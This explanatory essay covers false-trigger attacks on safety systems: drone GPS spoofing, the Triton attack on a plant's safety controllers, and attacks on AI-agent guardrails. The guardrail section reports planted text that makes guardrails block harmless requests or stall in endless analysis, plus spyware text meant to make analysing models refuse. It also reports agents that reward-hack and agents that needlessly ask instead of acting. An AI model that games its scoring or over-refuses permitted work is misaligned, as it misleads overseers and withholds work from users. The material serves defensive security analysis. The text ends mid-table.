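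A simple way to trigger a drone's failsafe falsely is to give the drone a forged position inside a no-fly zone. *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2015 demonstration in which Huang and Yang used this method to force a DJI drone to land. DJI, the largest manufacturer of consumer drones, has since stopped enforcing most of its no-fly zones, first in Europe and then, in January 2025, in the United States, where its drones now warn the pilot instead. A forged position should therefore no longer force a landing there, but a careless pilot can fly a drone into a zone where the software would previously have blocked it.

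Iran may have captured an American RQ-170 military drone by exploiting its return-home failsafe. It displayed the nearly intact aircraft in December 2011. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that his colleagues had jammed the drone's control link, which made it fly home by itself, and then spoofed its position so that it landed in Iran. Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, treat the spoofing as fact, but nobody has independently confirmed the engineer's account, and US officials blamed a malfunction.

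### Redirecting a drone through its failsafe

Noh and colleagues wanted to protect places such as airports from hostile drones. Jamming usually makes a drone hover or land, which leaves any explosives it carries in the protected area. They therefore studied how drones behave after losing satellite positioning and used this behaviour to move the drones elsewhere. They had government approval for the transmissions.

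| Drone | What it does when a satellite signal returns | Test | Largest error in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard | Hovers, using the satellite position again | 10 field trials | About 19° |
| DJI Phantom 4 | Hovers, using the satellite position again | 10 field trials | Less than 3° |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Resumes its planned route | 10 field trials | 10° |
| 3DR Solo | Stays in its failsafe until the pilot acts | Simulation with 15 false positions | Less than 9° |

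All four drones hover without satellite navigation when they lose the signal, which is sensible between tall buildings, where reception often fails briefly. The DJI and Parrot drones resume satellite navigation as soon as they receive a usable signal, even if it comes from the attacker. A hovering DJI drone corrects for drift, so if the forged signal shows it drifting east, it flies west. The Parrot drone flies towards its next waypoint based on its calculated position, so a false position changes its course.

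The 3DR Solo's failsafe is latched, so once it has started, the drone stops using the positions it receives and forged ones have no effect. To redirect a Solo, an attacker must keep the failsafe from starting, which requires a forged signal that closely matches the real one. According to Noh and colleagues, this is harder and more expensive than overpowering the real signal. The latch protects the drone from being led away, but it also lets a crude attack halt the mission. If the attacker jams the control link as well, the pilot cannot release the drone, and it may hover until its battery runs low.

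These results depend on strong assumptions. The attacker must detect and track the drone, identify its model and have analysed that model beforehand. The Phantom 4 also received signals from the Russian satellite system GLONASS, so the experimenters had to interfere with those signals too. In the Parrot trials, the experimenters already knew the drone's destination.

The trials also measured direction, not whether the drone reached a chosen place. A constant error of 10 degrees puts a drone about 170 metres off course after a kilometre, although an attacker who can see the drone could correct its course along the way. In *DPM*, Chen, Dong and Duan write that no existing method could guide a drone accurately to a desired location, and they propose one intended to do so.

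The Solo's failsafe compares the speed reported by satellite navigation with the speed its motion sensors predict, and starts only when the two have disagreed for about a second. A shorter delay would make the drone harder to redirect, but would also interrupt more flights near buildings that reflect the satellite signal. Noh and colleagues therefore expect any drone that has to complete its missions reliably to tolerate some disagreement between the two speeds.

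Evidence on newer drones is thinner. Noh and colleagues also made a DJI Mavic Pro move in the direction they intended, and *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (2022) included its successor, the Mavic 2 Pro, in spoofing tests. In *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues examine what an attacker needs to control a drone fully with forged GPS signals alone, when its software may also use cameras and other navigation aids. There seems to be no published field test of redirection on the models DJI sells today. These models have more cameras for navigation, which could expose a false position, but cameras are less useful at night or over water.

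Forged signals remain a threat. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) reports that authenticated satellite signals are still largely unavailable to civilian operators, and that spoofing has interfered with US Customs and Border Protection drone missions near the Mexican border.

Small position errors are especially hard to catch. According to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026), most defences for single drones ignore errors of up to 10 metres because ordinary satellite navigation produces them too. Ignoring them is often safe for a drone flying alone, but in a swarm the next drone may be less than 10 metres away.

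### Recovering from an attack in flight

Hovering and landing both abandon the mission, and landing may also be dangerous. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) points out that a drone that lands as soon as it detects an attack may come down in a hazardous place or fall into the attackers' hands. Researchers have therefore built recovery controllers, fallback controllers meant to finish the mission while the attack continues.

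The monitor for such a controller usually relies on physics. It knows the vehicle's last state x and the command u that the vehicle has just carried out, so a model f of the vehicle's motion can predict the next state:

predicted state = f(x, u)

The monitor raises an alarm if the measured state differs from this prediction by more than a threshold, like the anomaly detector that Arnström and Teixeira studied. Suppose a ground robot is commanded to drive at 1 metre per second for half a second. It should move half a metre. If its wheel sensor reports half a metre and its satellite receiver reports 4 metres, the receiver is probably wrong. If both report only 10 centimetres, the readings match each other but not the prediction, so something may have interfered with the motors.

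The prediction provides an independent reference, so the monitor can identify a false reading even when most sensors give false readings that agree with one another. Guo and colleagues tested this on a small wheeled robot in 20 experiments. The rates of false alarms and missed attacks both averaged below 1 per cent, and the average detection delay was at most 0.4 seconds. At least one of the robot's three sensors had to remain uncorrupted for the method to work.

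Once the monitor raises an alarm, the system can remove the suspect sensor from the calculations that control the vehicle. In *Software-based realtime recovery from sensor attacks on robotic vehicles*, Choi, Kate and colleagues replace each attacked sensor with software that predicts what the sensor should read. PID-Piper, which Dash's group introduced in 2021, instead uses a machine-learning controller to derive the motor commands. Other methods start from a state stored before the attack and calculate forwards.

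Some of these methods assume that every sensor is compromised and isolate them all. Dash and colleagues show how this can go wrong in an experiment with a real drone, in which they corrupted two of its five types of sensor. During the first attack, at take-off, the drone was supposed to climb to 10 metres. With every sensor isolated, the recovery controller calculated that the drone was still too low and sent it up to 18 metres. During the second attack, at landing, the drone took about 20 seconds longer than planned and came down 15 metres from its destination.

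Dash and colleagues propose DeLorean, a system that diagnoses the problem after an alarm and before recovery. It checks whether each measured quantity, such as position or rate of turn, has changed by more than its normal range in two successive comparisons. It then isolates only the sensors behind the abnormal quantities, keeps using the others, and fills the gaps with estimates based on stored data.

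They compared four methods in simulation. A mission counted as successful if the vehicle ended within 10 metres of its destination without crashing or stalling.

| Types of sensor attacked | Software sensors | PID-Piper | Isolating every sensor | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 88% |
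| 5 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 82% |

The two methods on the left fail badly against combined attacks because their models need some accurate readings. When three or more types of sensor were under attack, every mission using either method ended in a crash. DeLorean loses its advantage when all five types are under attack, since it then has to isolate every sensor too. The experimenters inserted the false data in software rather than physically attacking the sensors, and the tests had no obstacles in the vehicle's path.

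A successful recovery may still break other rules. The drone that rose to 18 metres would have violated any height limit between its planned 10 metres and 18. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) therefore presents a recovery method that also aims to respect limits on height, speed and flight area during an attack.

### When wind looks like an attack

A motion model that does not account for wind will predict the wrong position for a drone flying in it. In its original tests in 2021, PID-Piper raised no false alarms, and 83 per cent of missions under attack succeeded. Dash and colleagues later tested its detector and two others without any attack, in a simulated gentle breeze of 15 kilometres per hour. PID-Piper raised a false alarm in 15 per cent of the missions and the other two detectors in 20 per cent. DeLorean's diagnosis rejected most of these alarms, so DeLorean started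 a needless recovery in only 5 per cent.

Each method was tested on only 20 missions in the wind, so these percentages correspond to three or four false alarms compared with one. The diagnosis probably helps, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. On four real vehicles, the diagnosis wrongly identified an attack in 2 to 6 per cent of cases.

Dash and colleagues measured how much needless recoveries delayed missions, not whether they made missions fail. Missions took more than 10 per cent longer on average with the three simpler methods, compared with about 1 per cent longer with DeLorean. A company might make 1,000 delivery flights of 20 minutes each in such a breeze. With false alarms on 15 per cent of flights and a 10 per cent delay each time, it would lose five hours of flying time. With false alarms on 5 per cent and a 1 per cent delay, it would lose ten minutes. Even losing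 five hours may be reasonable if it prevents one crash.

An attacker can increase the harm from false alarms by causing them on purpose. Recovery from an attack used 14 to 22 per cent more battery charge on the real vehicles, because the motors work harder and the flight takes longer. Repeated short disturbances might therefore drain the battery until the low-battery failsafe takes over, although nobody seems to have tested this. An attacker who cannot control the wind, as Dash and colleagues assume, can still wait for a windy day, when a smaller disturbance is enough to cross the threshold.

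A weak disturbance can also stay below the threshold, so some detectors add up small discrepancies over time. With this method, the detector found persistent false data in all the sensors within 3.3 seconds, but false data in the satellite receiver alone could go unnoticed for 15 to 18 seconds. DeLorean must therefore store data from further back than that, or it might try to recover from a state that was already false. When the experimenters varied the false data to evade detection for longer, the drone strayed at most about 3 metres from its path, and DeLorean still recovered it.

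A recovery controller may also lack abilities that the main controller has. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, built a small drone based on the Simplex architecture. Its main controller can plan missions and avoid obstacles, while its recovery controller has only the basic functions to keep the drone flying. The monitor switches to the recovery controller if the main controller's commands stop arriving for too long, or if the drone's orientation is too far from the intended one.

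Switching controllers saved the drone in two tests, when malware flooded the communication channel and when it shut down the main controller. In a third test, the malware overloaded the memory that both controllers shared, and the drone crashed. With a limit on the malware's memory traffic, the drone wobbled and then steadied itself. The rules for switching also let anyone who can delay the commands take away the drone's ability to avoid obstacles.

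### Triton: malware in a plant's safety system

Industrial plants separate control from protection more strictly than small drones can. A process control system runs the plant, and a safety instrumented system shuts down all or part of it if a pressure, temperature or level crosses a limit. Engineers call such a shutdown a trip. The safety system has its own controllers and often its own sensors and valves.

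In 2017, attackers installed malware, now known as Triton, on Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers at a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. A US indictment unsealed in March 2022 charges Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. It alleges that he and others broke into the refinery's systems between May and September 2017, and that the malware caused a fault that led the safety system to shut the refinery down twice. The charges remain allegations, but the technical investigations agree with the main points.

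The security company FireEye, whose subsidiary Mandiant investigated the incident, published its findings in December 2017. The attackers had gained remote access to a computer used to program the safety controllers and tried to load their own code onto them. Each controller has three processors that check one another's work. When a comparison of the processors' program code failed, the controllers went into their safe state and the plant shut down. The controllers were fail-closed, so tampering with them caused a shutdown even though the industrial process had not exceeded any limit.

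The attackers also needed the plant to make a mistake. The controllers have a physical key switch that should be in the programming position only while engineers are changing the program. The plant had left the switch in that position, which allowed the attackers to load their code over the network.

The shutdowns eventually exposed the intrusion. Julian Gutmanis, who took part in the response, said in a 2019 conference talk that the first shutdown, in June 2017, looked like an equipment fault. The plant returned to operation with the attackers still in its network. Investigators found the malware only after more controllers tripped in August.

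### What the attackers could have done

FireEye described three ways an attacker could use this kind of access. They could shut down a plant that is operating safely, which is a false-trigger attack. They could change the safety system's rules so that it no longer reacts if a dangerous condition happens to arise. Or they could change the rules and also use the process control system to create the dangerous condition.

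The Triton attack caused only unintended trips. FireEye concluded with moderate confidence that the attackers had shut the plant down by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage. Its main reason was that they repeatedly tried to install working code when they could have stopped the plant with a simple halt command. The indictment also alleges that they designed the malware to keep the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. Triton was therefore probably meant for a suppression attack and caused a false trigger only because it failed.

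Like any suppression attack, this one could have caused harm only if the process also became dangerous. The US Department of Homeland Security, whose analysis calls the malware HatMan, pointed out that disabling a safety system does not make a normally running process unsafe. Press reports on the investigation named explosions and a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide as the worst possible outcomes. No evidence has emerged that the attackers tried to cause either in 2017.

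The controllers in this case tripped because the attackers' code failed a consistency check. Code that passed every check could have remained in place until the plant needed the controllers' protection, so the case does not show that fail-closed controllers defeat such attacks. The attackers may not have given up, since the indictment alleges that in 2018 they researched refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into the company that owned them.

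### Why a plant trip is not harmless

A trip stops production but leaves hot, pressurised and flammable materials in the plant. Operators have to cool, drain or vent them, or hold them safely until production resumes. During the restart, temperatures and levels pass through ranges rarely reached in normal operation, and operators do by hand much of what the control system normally does. They may also have to bypass some trips temporarily, because a low-flow trip, for example, would otherwise stop a pump that has just started.

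The March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and injured 180, happened during a restart. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while an instrument wrongly showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The restart followed planned maintenance rather than a trip, but a trip forces an unscheduled restart.

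Holding a plant in standby can also be dangerous. In February 2015, a unit at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, went into a standby mode called Safe Park after a machine began to vibrate strongly. The Chemical Safety Board found that a worn valve failed to maintain the catalyst barrier between the hydrocarbon and air sides of the unit. Two days later, while workers were preparing a repair, hydrocarbons flowed backwards through the unit and exploded. Large debris landed near tanks of hydrofluoric acid, which is extremely toxic. No attacker was involved here either, but the accident shows that a safety response can be unsafe if the equipment it relies on is worn.

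### The price of a false response

The harm from a false response varies widely across these three settings. A needless recovery on a research drone usually wastes a few minutes and some battery charge. A drone that lands in the wrong place may be lost with its cargo and could injure someone below, but the financial loss is often limited to the price of a small aircraft. A false plant trip stops production, possibly for days, and exposes workers to the hazards of a restart.

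Plant engineers already account for false trips, in which the safety system shuts down a healthy plant. They estimate how often these will happen, called the spurious trip rate, and often require two of three sensors to agree before a trip. But these estimates normally describe random equipment faults. An attacker with access to the safety controllers could trip the plant whenever they chose, including just after it had restarted.

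Responding to a false trip also requires more judgement than responding to a false landing. A drone operator who suspects an attack can usually keep the aircraft on the ground until someone has examined it. An idle plant loses money every day, so its managers have a strong incentive to attribute the trip to an equipment fault and restart. The Saudi plant did this in June 2017 while the attackers still had access to its network, and its operators could not know whether the safety system would work if the restart went wrong.

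## Do guardrails on AI agents have the same weakness?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task step by step, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment service. Many agents have a guardrail, a runtime monitor that checks the agent's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Guardrails have the same weakness as the safety layers in drones and industrial plants, because an attacker can make a guardrail report false violations or overload it so that it can't finish its checks. Often the attacker only needs text that the agent will read, rather than a transmitter or access to the system.

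### Where guardrails sit around an agent

Developers can place a guardrail at four points, and different people can influence what it checks at each.

| What the guardrail checks | Who can influence it | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The user, or someone who has altered the user's software | Refusing the request |
| Content the agent fetches, such as web pages, files and messages | Anyone who can publish or send it | Leaving the content out or stopping the task |
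| The action the agent proposes | Indirectly, anyone whose content the agent has read | Blocking the action or asking a person to approve it |
| The agent's output | Indirectly, anyone whose content the agent has read | Withholding the answer or handing over to a weaker model |

Some products also end or pause the whole session after repeated violations.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail of the third kind for a simulated agent that organises medical evacuations. The guardrail tries each proposed action on a copy of the system's data and allows the real action only if the result breaks no rule. If the evidence for a violation is weak, it either refuses the action or passes the decision to an operator, depending on its settings.

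Guardrails also differ in how they decide what to block. The simplest apply fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden words. Others are classifiers, models that score each text by how harmful it seems. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards a third type, in which a language model reads the whole context, writes an analysis and then allows or blocks the action. This type can recognise an action that is dangerous only because of what happened earlier.

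A guardrail usually has to read what the agent has fetched, and strangers wrote much of that. A programming agent reads files that outside contributors have edited, and a shopping agent reads pages that sellers control. An attacker who forges a satellite signal needs a transmitter within range of the drone, but a single web page can reach every agent that visits it.

### Making a guardrail block harmless requests

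Most research on attacks against guardrails concerns harmful requests that get through, but Zhang, Xiong and Mao examined the false-trigger attack in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2025, first posted in 2024). The victim uses software that adds a fixed template to every request. The attacker inserts a short text into this template, for example by exploiting a flaw in the software or by offering a doctored template for download. Every request the victim sends then contains the attacker's text.

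In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker has a copy of the guardrail and can calculate which changes to the text make it more likely to report a false violation. A weaker attacker can only send queries and see the answers. Two other versions corrupt the model with poisoned training examples.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on harmless requests, including general questions, programming and mathematics. They tested it against Meta's openly available Llama Guard guardrail models and against several chat models that refuse unsafe requests themselves. The table gives the share of harmless requests blocked when the text came after the request.

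| Guardrail or model | Attacker has a copy | Attacker can only send queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 85.1% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 99.9% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | – | 15.5% |

Adding about 30 characters of ordinary English words to requests made Llama Guard 3 block over 97 per cent of them. The newer versions of Llama Guard were no harder to attack. When the text was inserted at a random place in the request, the first version blocked 53.5 per cent of requests and the third blocked 83.5 per cent. The developers had presumably made the series better at catching harmful content without testing it against deliberate false alarms.

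GPT-4o was much more resistant. A text developed on Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2 to block 65.8 per cent of requests, but caused GPT-4o to block only 0.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning makes a model less sensitive to meaningless text. This is uncertain, because GPT-4o does not normally write out long reasoning before it answers, and its size or training could also explain the difference.

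The researchers tested two defences. One randomly alters parts of each request, and the other adds protective text optimised to resist attacks. They lowered the attack's success rate to around 40 per cent, but they also made the guardrail less accurate. Even without an attack, it caught fewer than 30 per cent of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10 per cent of harmless ones. If 100 out of 10,000 requests were unsafe, it would miss more than 70 of them and block more than 990 harmless ones.

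The main limit of this attack is that it requires edit access to the user's templates. Someone with that access can often do more harm than blocking requests, although blocked requests may attract less attention. The user can also find the inserted text by inspecting the template.

An attacker who uses fetched content doesn't need access to the user's computer. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) studied models that answer questions using retrieved documents. Harmful text in those documents made the models refuse harmless questions. The effect depended on the amount of harmful text, its position, the subject and the model. The refusals came from the models themselves rather than a separate guardrail, and the study did not examine a particular attacker. But anyone who can add a document to the collection could cause the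 same refusals.

### Trapping a guardrail in its own analysis

Newer guardrails that write an analysis before deciding may be less sensitive to a few meaningless words, but attackers can slow them down. Zhou and colleagues put text into fetched content that imitated the format of a guardrail's own safety analysis. The guardrail treated the imitation as part of its task and kept adding to the analysis long after it would normally have decided. Measurements inside a model showed that it gave 9.6 times more weight than usual to the headings in its own output, which suggests that the analysis kept growing because each heading prompted more text in the same pattern.

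The attacker in this study cannot see the target guardrail, its instructions or the user's task, and cannot make the agent visit a particular page. They develop the attack text on an openly available guardrail, publish it and wait for an agent to read it. The attack can succeed even if the guardrail eventually gives the right verdict, because the agent has to wait for that verdict.

The attack text made the analysis 13 to 63 times longer than harmless text of the same length did, across eight guardrail models, including the one used to develop the text. Six earlier methods of slowing down language models lengthened the analysis by a factor of at most 1.2 on the one model used for comparison. Many of those methods insert a puzzle or another distracting task, which a guardrail tends to check rather than carry out.

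The experimenters then attacked complete agent systems. These are some of their results.

| System | Location of the text | Average increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, a programming agent | Project description file | 25.9 times more tokens | 36.3 times |
| LangGraph, several cooperating agents | Message between agents | 8.0 times longer wait | 148 times |
| BrowserGym, a web agent | Hidden part of a web page | 27.6 times longer wait | 131 times |

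Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The 148-fold delay occurred in the worst single check, which took just over 12 minutes instead of about five seconds.

When agents share a guardrail, the delay spreads to agents that never read the attacker's text. In one LangGraph test, four agents shared a guardrail that handled one check at a time. While it was stuck on one agent's document, the others waited 113 to 146 seconds, and the system completed 23.3 per cent less work. Waymo's taxis had a similar problem when many of them waited for the same remote staff, but in this test a single document caused the queue.

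In a software project, the attack can also persist, because the file stays in the project and affects every later session that reads it, including other developers' sessions. Zhou and colleagues put the guardrail's total delay for a typical programming task at over 59 minutes, compared with 138 seconds normally. The higher figure matches the normal delay multiplied by the average increase in tokens, so it appears to be an estimate rather than a measurement. The text also caused the guardrail to rate some legitimate actions as high-risk, when it gave no action that rating without the text.

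A time limit did not solve the problem. Fail-open guardrails let unchecked actions through when time ran out. In the web test, a fail-closed guardrail with a 30-second limit blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three of ten tasks instead of five.

With only ten tasks, that drop could partly be chance. The programming results cover three tasks for each type of file, although the experiment's description mentions 20. A fourth test, on a desktop agent, produced a 14-fold delay only after the experimenters forced the guardrail to continue past its normal stopping point, which an attacker who can only supply text could not do.

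The study also reports that more capable models get stuck for longer, but the results of its own web test are mixed. The same text multiplied the delay by 27.6 on GPT-4o-mini but only by 6.9 on DeepSeek-R1, a model built for long reasoning. The attack worked on models from several companies, so the weakness is probably not specific to one product.

### Pauses and rerouting in commercial products

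Zhou and colleagues could not test the guardrails in commercial programming agents because the companies do not show the guardrails' analyses. In March 2026, Anthropic described the guardrail in the auto mode of Claude Code, its programming agent. A classifier checks riskier actions before they run. When it blocks one, the agent can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the session pauses for the user, or ends if the agent is running without one.

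Anthropic reported that the complete system wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of actions in a sample of real use. If errors are independent, an agent that makes 25 checked actions has a chance of

1 − 0.996²⁵ ≈ 9.5 per cent

of at least one false block. Three in a row would occur about once in 16 million sets of three actions. But an attacker who found a reliable way to trigger the classifier could pause the session almost as easily as block one action.

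This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the content the agent has fetched, so the text that Zhou and colleagues used would not reach it directly. An attacker would first have to influence the agent's actions, for example by making a suspicious-looking command seem necessary for a task.

Other products respond by switching models. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it acknowledged that its classifiers for dangerous weapons sometimes flagged normal content, and let affected users continue the conversation with the older Sonnet 4. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would send some requests for its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2 if they looked like cyberattacks. It expected this to affect a small part of its traffic but warned that legitimate security work could also be rerouted.

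Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, reports that an improved system refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the false-alarm rate could be lower. Like other monitors' error rates, this figure describes ordinary use rather than deliberate attacks.

### Changing the model's activations

A safety response can also take place inside the model. While a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs in order to change its behaviour. The basic method adds a fixed list v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations h:

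h ← h + αv

Applying this at every step would also affect harmless answers, so some methods add a gate that switches the change on only when a detector finds signs of unwanted behaviour. *GAPS* (2026) describes gates with a value g(h) between 0 and 1:

h ← h + α g(h) v

If g(h) is 0, nothing changes. *GAPS* itself uses a separate gate for each number in the list. Each gate changes its number only if the current value is more typical of the unwanted behaviour than of the wanted behaviour.

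Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, tested a gated system in which agents saw three items and an instruction, and had to either act on the right item or ask which one the user meant. When the instruction was clear, most of the models still asked in more than 80 per cent of cases.

The gate uses two detectors, each of which reads the model's activations. One estimates whether the instruction is clear, and the other whether the model is about to ask a question. If the instruction seems clear and a question is coming, the system changes the activations once, just before the model starts its answer:

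h ← h + (c − h·d) d

Here d is a unit vector whose direction separates asking from acting, and h·d measures how far the activations h lie along it. The formula sets h·d to c and leaves the part of h perpendicular to d unchanged.

The choice of c matters a great deal. Setting the measurement to its average when a model acts turned only 12 to 20 per cent of needless questions into actions in four of the five models tested. Moving it past that average by the full gap between the asking and acting averages turned 72 to 100 per cent into actions across all five. If the measurement averages 3 when a model asks and −1 when it acts, for example, the first setting is −1 and the second is −5. The stronger change also moved the activations far from their average during normal behaviour.

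A small model from the Qwen family made 57 errors with the gated system over three runs of 200 scenarios each, compared with 272 without it. Instructing the model in the prompt not to ask unnecessary questions did not help and slightly increased corrections from a simulated supervisor. With the gated system, however, the model acted on ambiguous instructions when it should have asked 28 times in about 300 cases, up from 19.

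Zavattari and colleagues used control directions to check whether the change worked for the reason they intended. Random directions had almost no effect. They also tried a "style" direction, calculated from the difference between telling a model always to ask and telling it never to ask. This had little effect in the Qwen model, but in Google's gemma-2-2b it reduced the supervisor's simulated workload by 89 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the intended direction. In gemma-2-2b, a change meant to correct one decision therefore overlaps with a general preference for a type of answer. They conclude that the gate makes the method selective, while the best direction varies between models. An attacker who can make the gate open at the wrong time therefore defeats that selectivity.

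A gate based on activations can be wrong even without an attacker. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, studied agents that exploit a flaw in how their work is scored instead of doing the task. They trained several versions of a model on different mixtures of normal and cheating examples, then measured an internal signal associated with cheating. The version trained only on cheating examples had the highest average signal, 0.966 out of 1, but cheated in 1.9 per cent of its steps. A version trained on an equal mixture averaged 0.894 and cheated in 45 per cent of its steps.

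A gate that opened whenever this signal was high would therefore open at many steps where no cheating followed. Wilhelm and Kao found that constant activation steering reduced cheating the most, while gated steering did not help consistently. The signal alone is too weak a predictor of what the agent will do next, and predictions improved when they added information about the model's uncertainty and the situation.

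No published attack appears to deliberately trigger activation steering through its detector. The closest studies concern tampering. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) poisons the examples that developers use to calculate v, and *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026) examines malicious code and data in ready-made packages for activation steering. The risk of false triggering is an inference from how these systems work.

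In the system that Zavattari and colleagues built, an attacker would need an ambiguous instruction that the first detector classed as clear. The agent would then guess instead of asking, as it already did by accident in a few cases per hundred. Activation steering may offer another route. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering meant to make a model more helpful with harmless requests, or better at producing a data format, also made it easier to prompt the model into giving harmful answers. If a gate controlled this steering, an attacker who could open the gate might be able to choose when to weaken the model's defences.

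### When stopping an agent does harm

A false alarm that stops an AI agent does almost no harm. Unlike a drone or a car, the agent cannot fall out of the air or block a motorway, and the user can often restart it and lose only a few minutes. Refusing a single action may do even less harm. In the simulations by Kekatos and colleagues, four out of five missions in which the guardrail refused an action still reached an outcome that followed the rules.

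The other fifth did not recover, and in a medical evacuation a delay could be fatal. The guardrail compares written reports with a fixed list of suspicious terms. Under the stricter of its two settings, one such term can lead to a refusal even though the evidence is weak. Someone who can add a term to a report might therefore be able to delay a legitimate flight, although this too is an inference and not one of the reported attacks.

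Pausing also does harm when a task is safe before it starts and after it ends, but not in between. A bank's software normally completes a transfer in full or cancels it. An agent that works across separate websites has no such protection, and may already have paid for a non-refundable flight when the guardrail blocks the hotel booking. Interrupting the move of a company's data to a new system can do more damage. If the agent stops after 600 of 1,000 tables, each system holds part of the records, and new orders may go to the wrong one. Recovery may take days, as it may after a plant trip. Handing the task to a weaker model midway could add mistakes, since that model has to finish a plan it might not have been able to make.

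Attackers have the clearest reason to stop an agent when its task is to find them. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) reports spyware that opens with text apparently meant for AI systems that analyse suspicious files. If such a system passes the start of a file to a language model without marking it as untrusted, the model may refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious code. This false trigger of the model's guardrail would then stop the analysis system from raising an alarm about the spyware.

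The trick appears in real malware, but the account does not show how often it has worked. According to the same account, conventional methods such as matching known patterns or observing a program's behavior still detect the malware. WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, discusses a similar trick that hides the text in a code comment. It recommends checking results with several methods and models, and investigating further when an AI system returns no result.

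## What must an attack-surface analysis of the safety layer cover?

The attack surface of a safety layer is every point where an attacker can influence it. Security assessments of a whole vehicle or plant tend to treat the safety layer as a defence, so they focus on how it might fail to act. An analysis of the layer itself must also cover how an attacker could make it act when nothing is wrong.

### The steps of the analysis

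The analyst first lists every monitor and its response. The list is often longer than the safety documents suggest, because many monitors go by other names. A timer that restarts a frozen computer, a temperature limit that cuts power to a motor and a server that locks out a vehicle after suspicious messages are all monitors, because each checks a rule and acts on the result. Each entry should include the rule, the threshold and the response. It should also state whether the response is latched, whether the monitor is fail-open or fail-closed, and which response takes priority if two monitors report violations at once.

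The next step is to trace each input back to its physical or digital source. Design diagrams often stop at a signal such as "distance to obstacle". In a car, tracking software may calculate that distance from LiDAR points, which come from light reflected off a surface. The mirror attack by Yahia and colleagues works at the surface, before any software is involved. For a guardrail, the source may be a web page and the people who can edit it. Tracing also shows when two apparently independent inputs share a source. If a drone gets both its position and its time from one satellite receiver, comparing them will not expose a forged signal that keeps the two consistent.

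The analyst then marks who can influence each source, in which direction, from what distance, and with what equipment and knowledge. For example, someone who can only delay replies to TCAS queries can make a false aircraft seem further away, but not closer. The analysis should also include people with legitimate access. *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* (Cusimano and Gale, 2018) states that authorised users account for a significant proportion of cyberattacks on industrial control systems, and that contractors may connect insecure laptops.

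The analysis then lists the states in which each safety response does more harm than carrying on. Analysts can look for these states by varying the speed, height, weather, remaining charge, people nearby and stage of the task. They should also note whether an attacker could recognise each state. Anyone at the roadside can see how closely one car follows another, but few outsiders would know that an AI agent is halfway through moving a database. The manufacturer often can't complete the list alone. A drone maker, for example, knows how its drone lands, but the delivery company knows which roads and playgrounds lie under the route.

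Every monitor also depends on services that don't measure the hazard, such as a clock, a network, remote staff or a cloud server. The analyst records what happens when each one is wrong, late or missing. If a monitor rejects messages more than two seconds old and its clock jumps ahead by ten seconds, it will reject every genuine message. Remote staff have limited capacity. If 50 vehicles ask for help at once and ten people each need two minutes per request, the last vehicles will wait ten minutes for an answer.

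The analysis must also cover update and configuration paths, because anyone who can change a threshold, a map or the response itself doesn't have to deceive the monitor. It should include temporary settings, such as the key switch that the Saudi plant had left in the programming position before the Triton attack.

Finally, the analyst traces how the system returns to normal operation, recording who or what ends the safety response, on what evidence, and whether an attacker could block or fake that step. Blocking it prolongs the response to a false trigger, and faking it during a real emergency stops the protection while the danger remains, as a suppression attack would.

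The analysts can then rate the risks and test the worst ones. They should restrict access to the document because it lists the worst moment for each response. In a podcast on industrial safety standards, Ed Marszal, the head of the consultancy Kenexis, warns that the wrong people can use a plant's hazard study as an instruction manual for blowing up the plant.

### A delivery drone as an example

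The table applies these steps to an invented delivery drone with four failsafes. The times are illustrative.

| Trigger | Trusted signal | Who can influence it | Response | Harmful states | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
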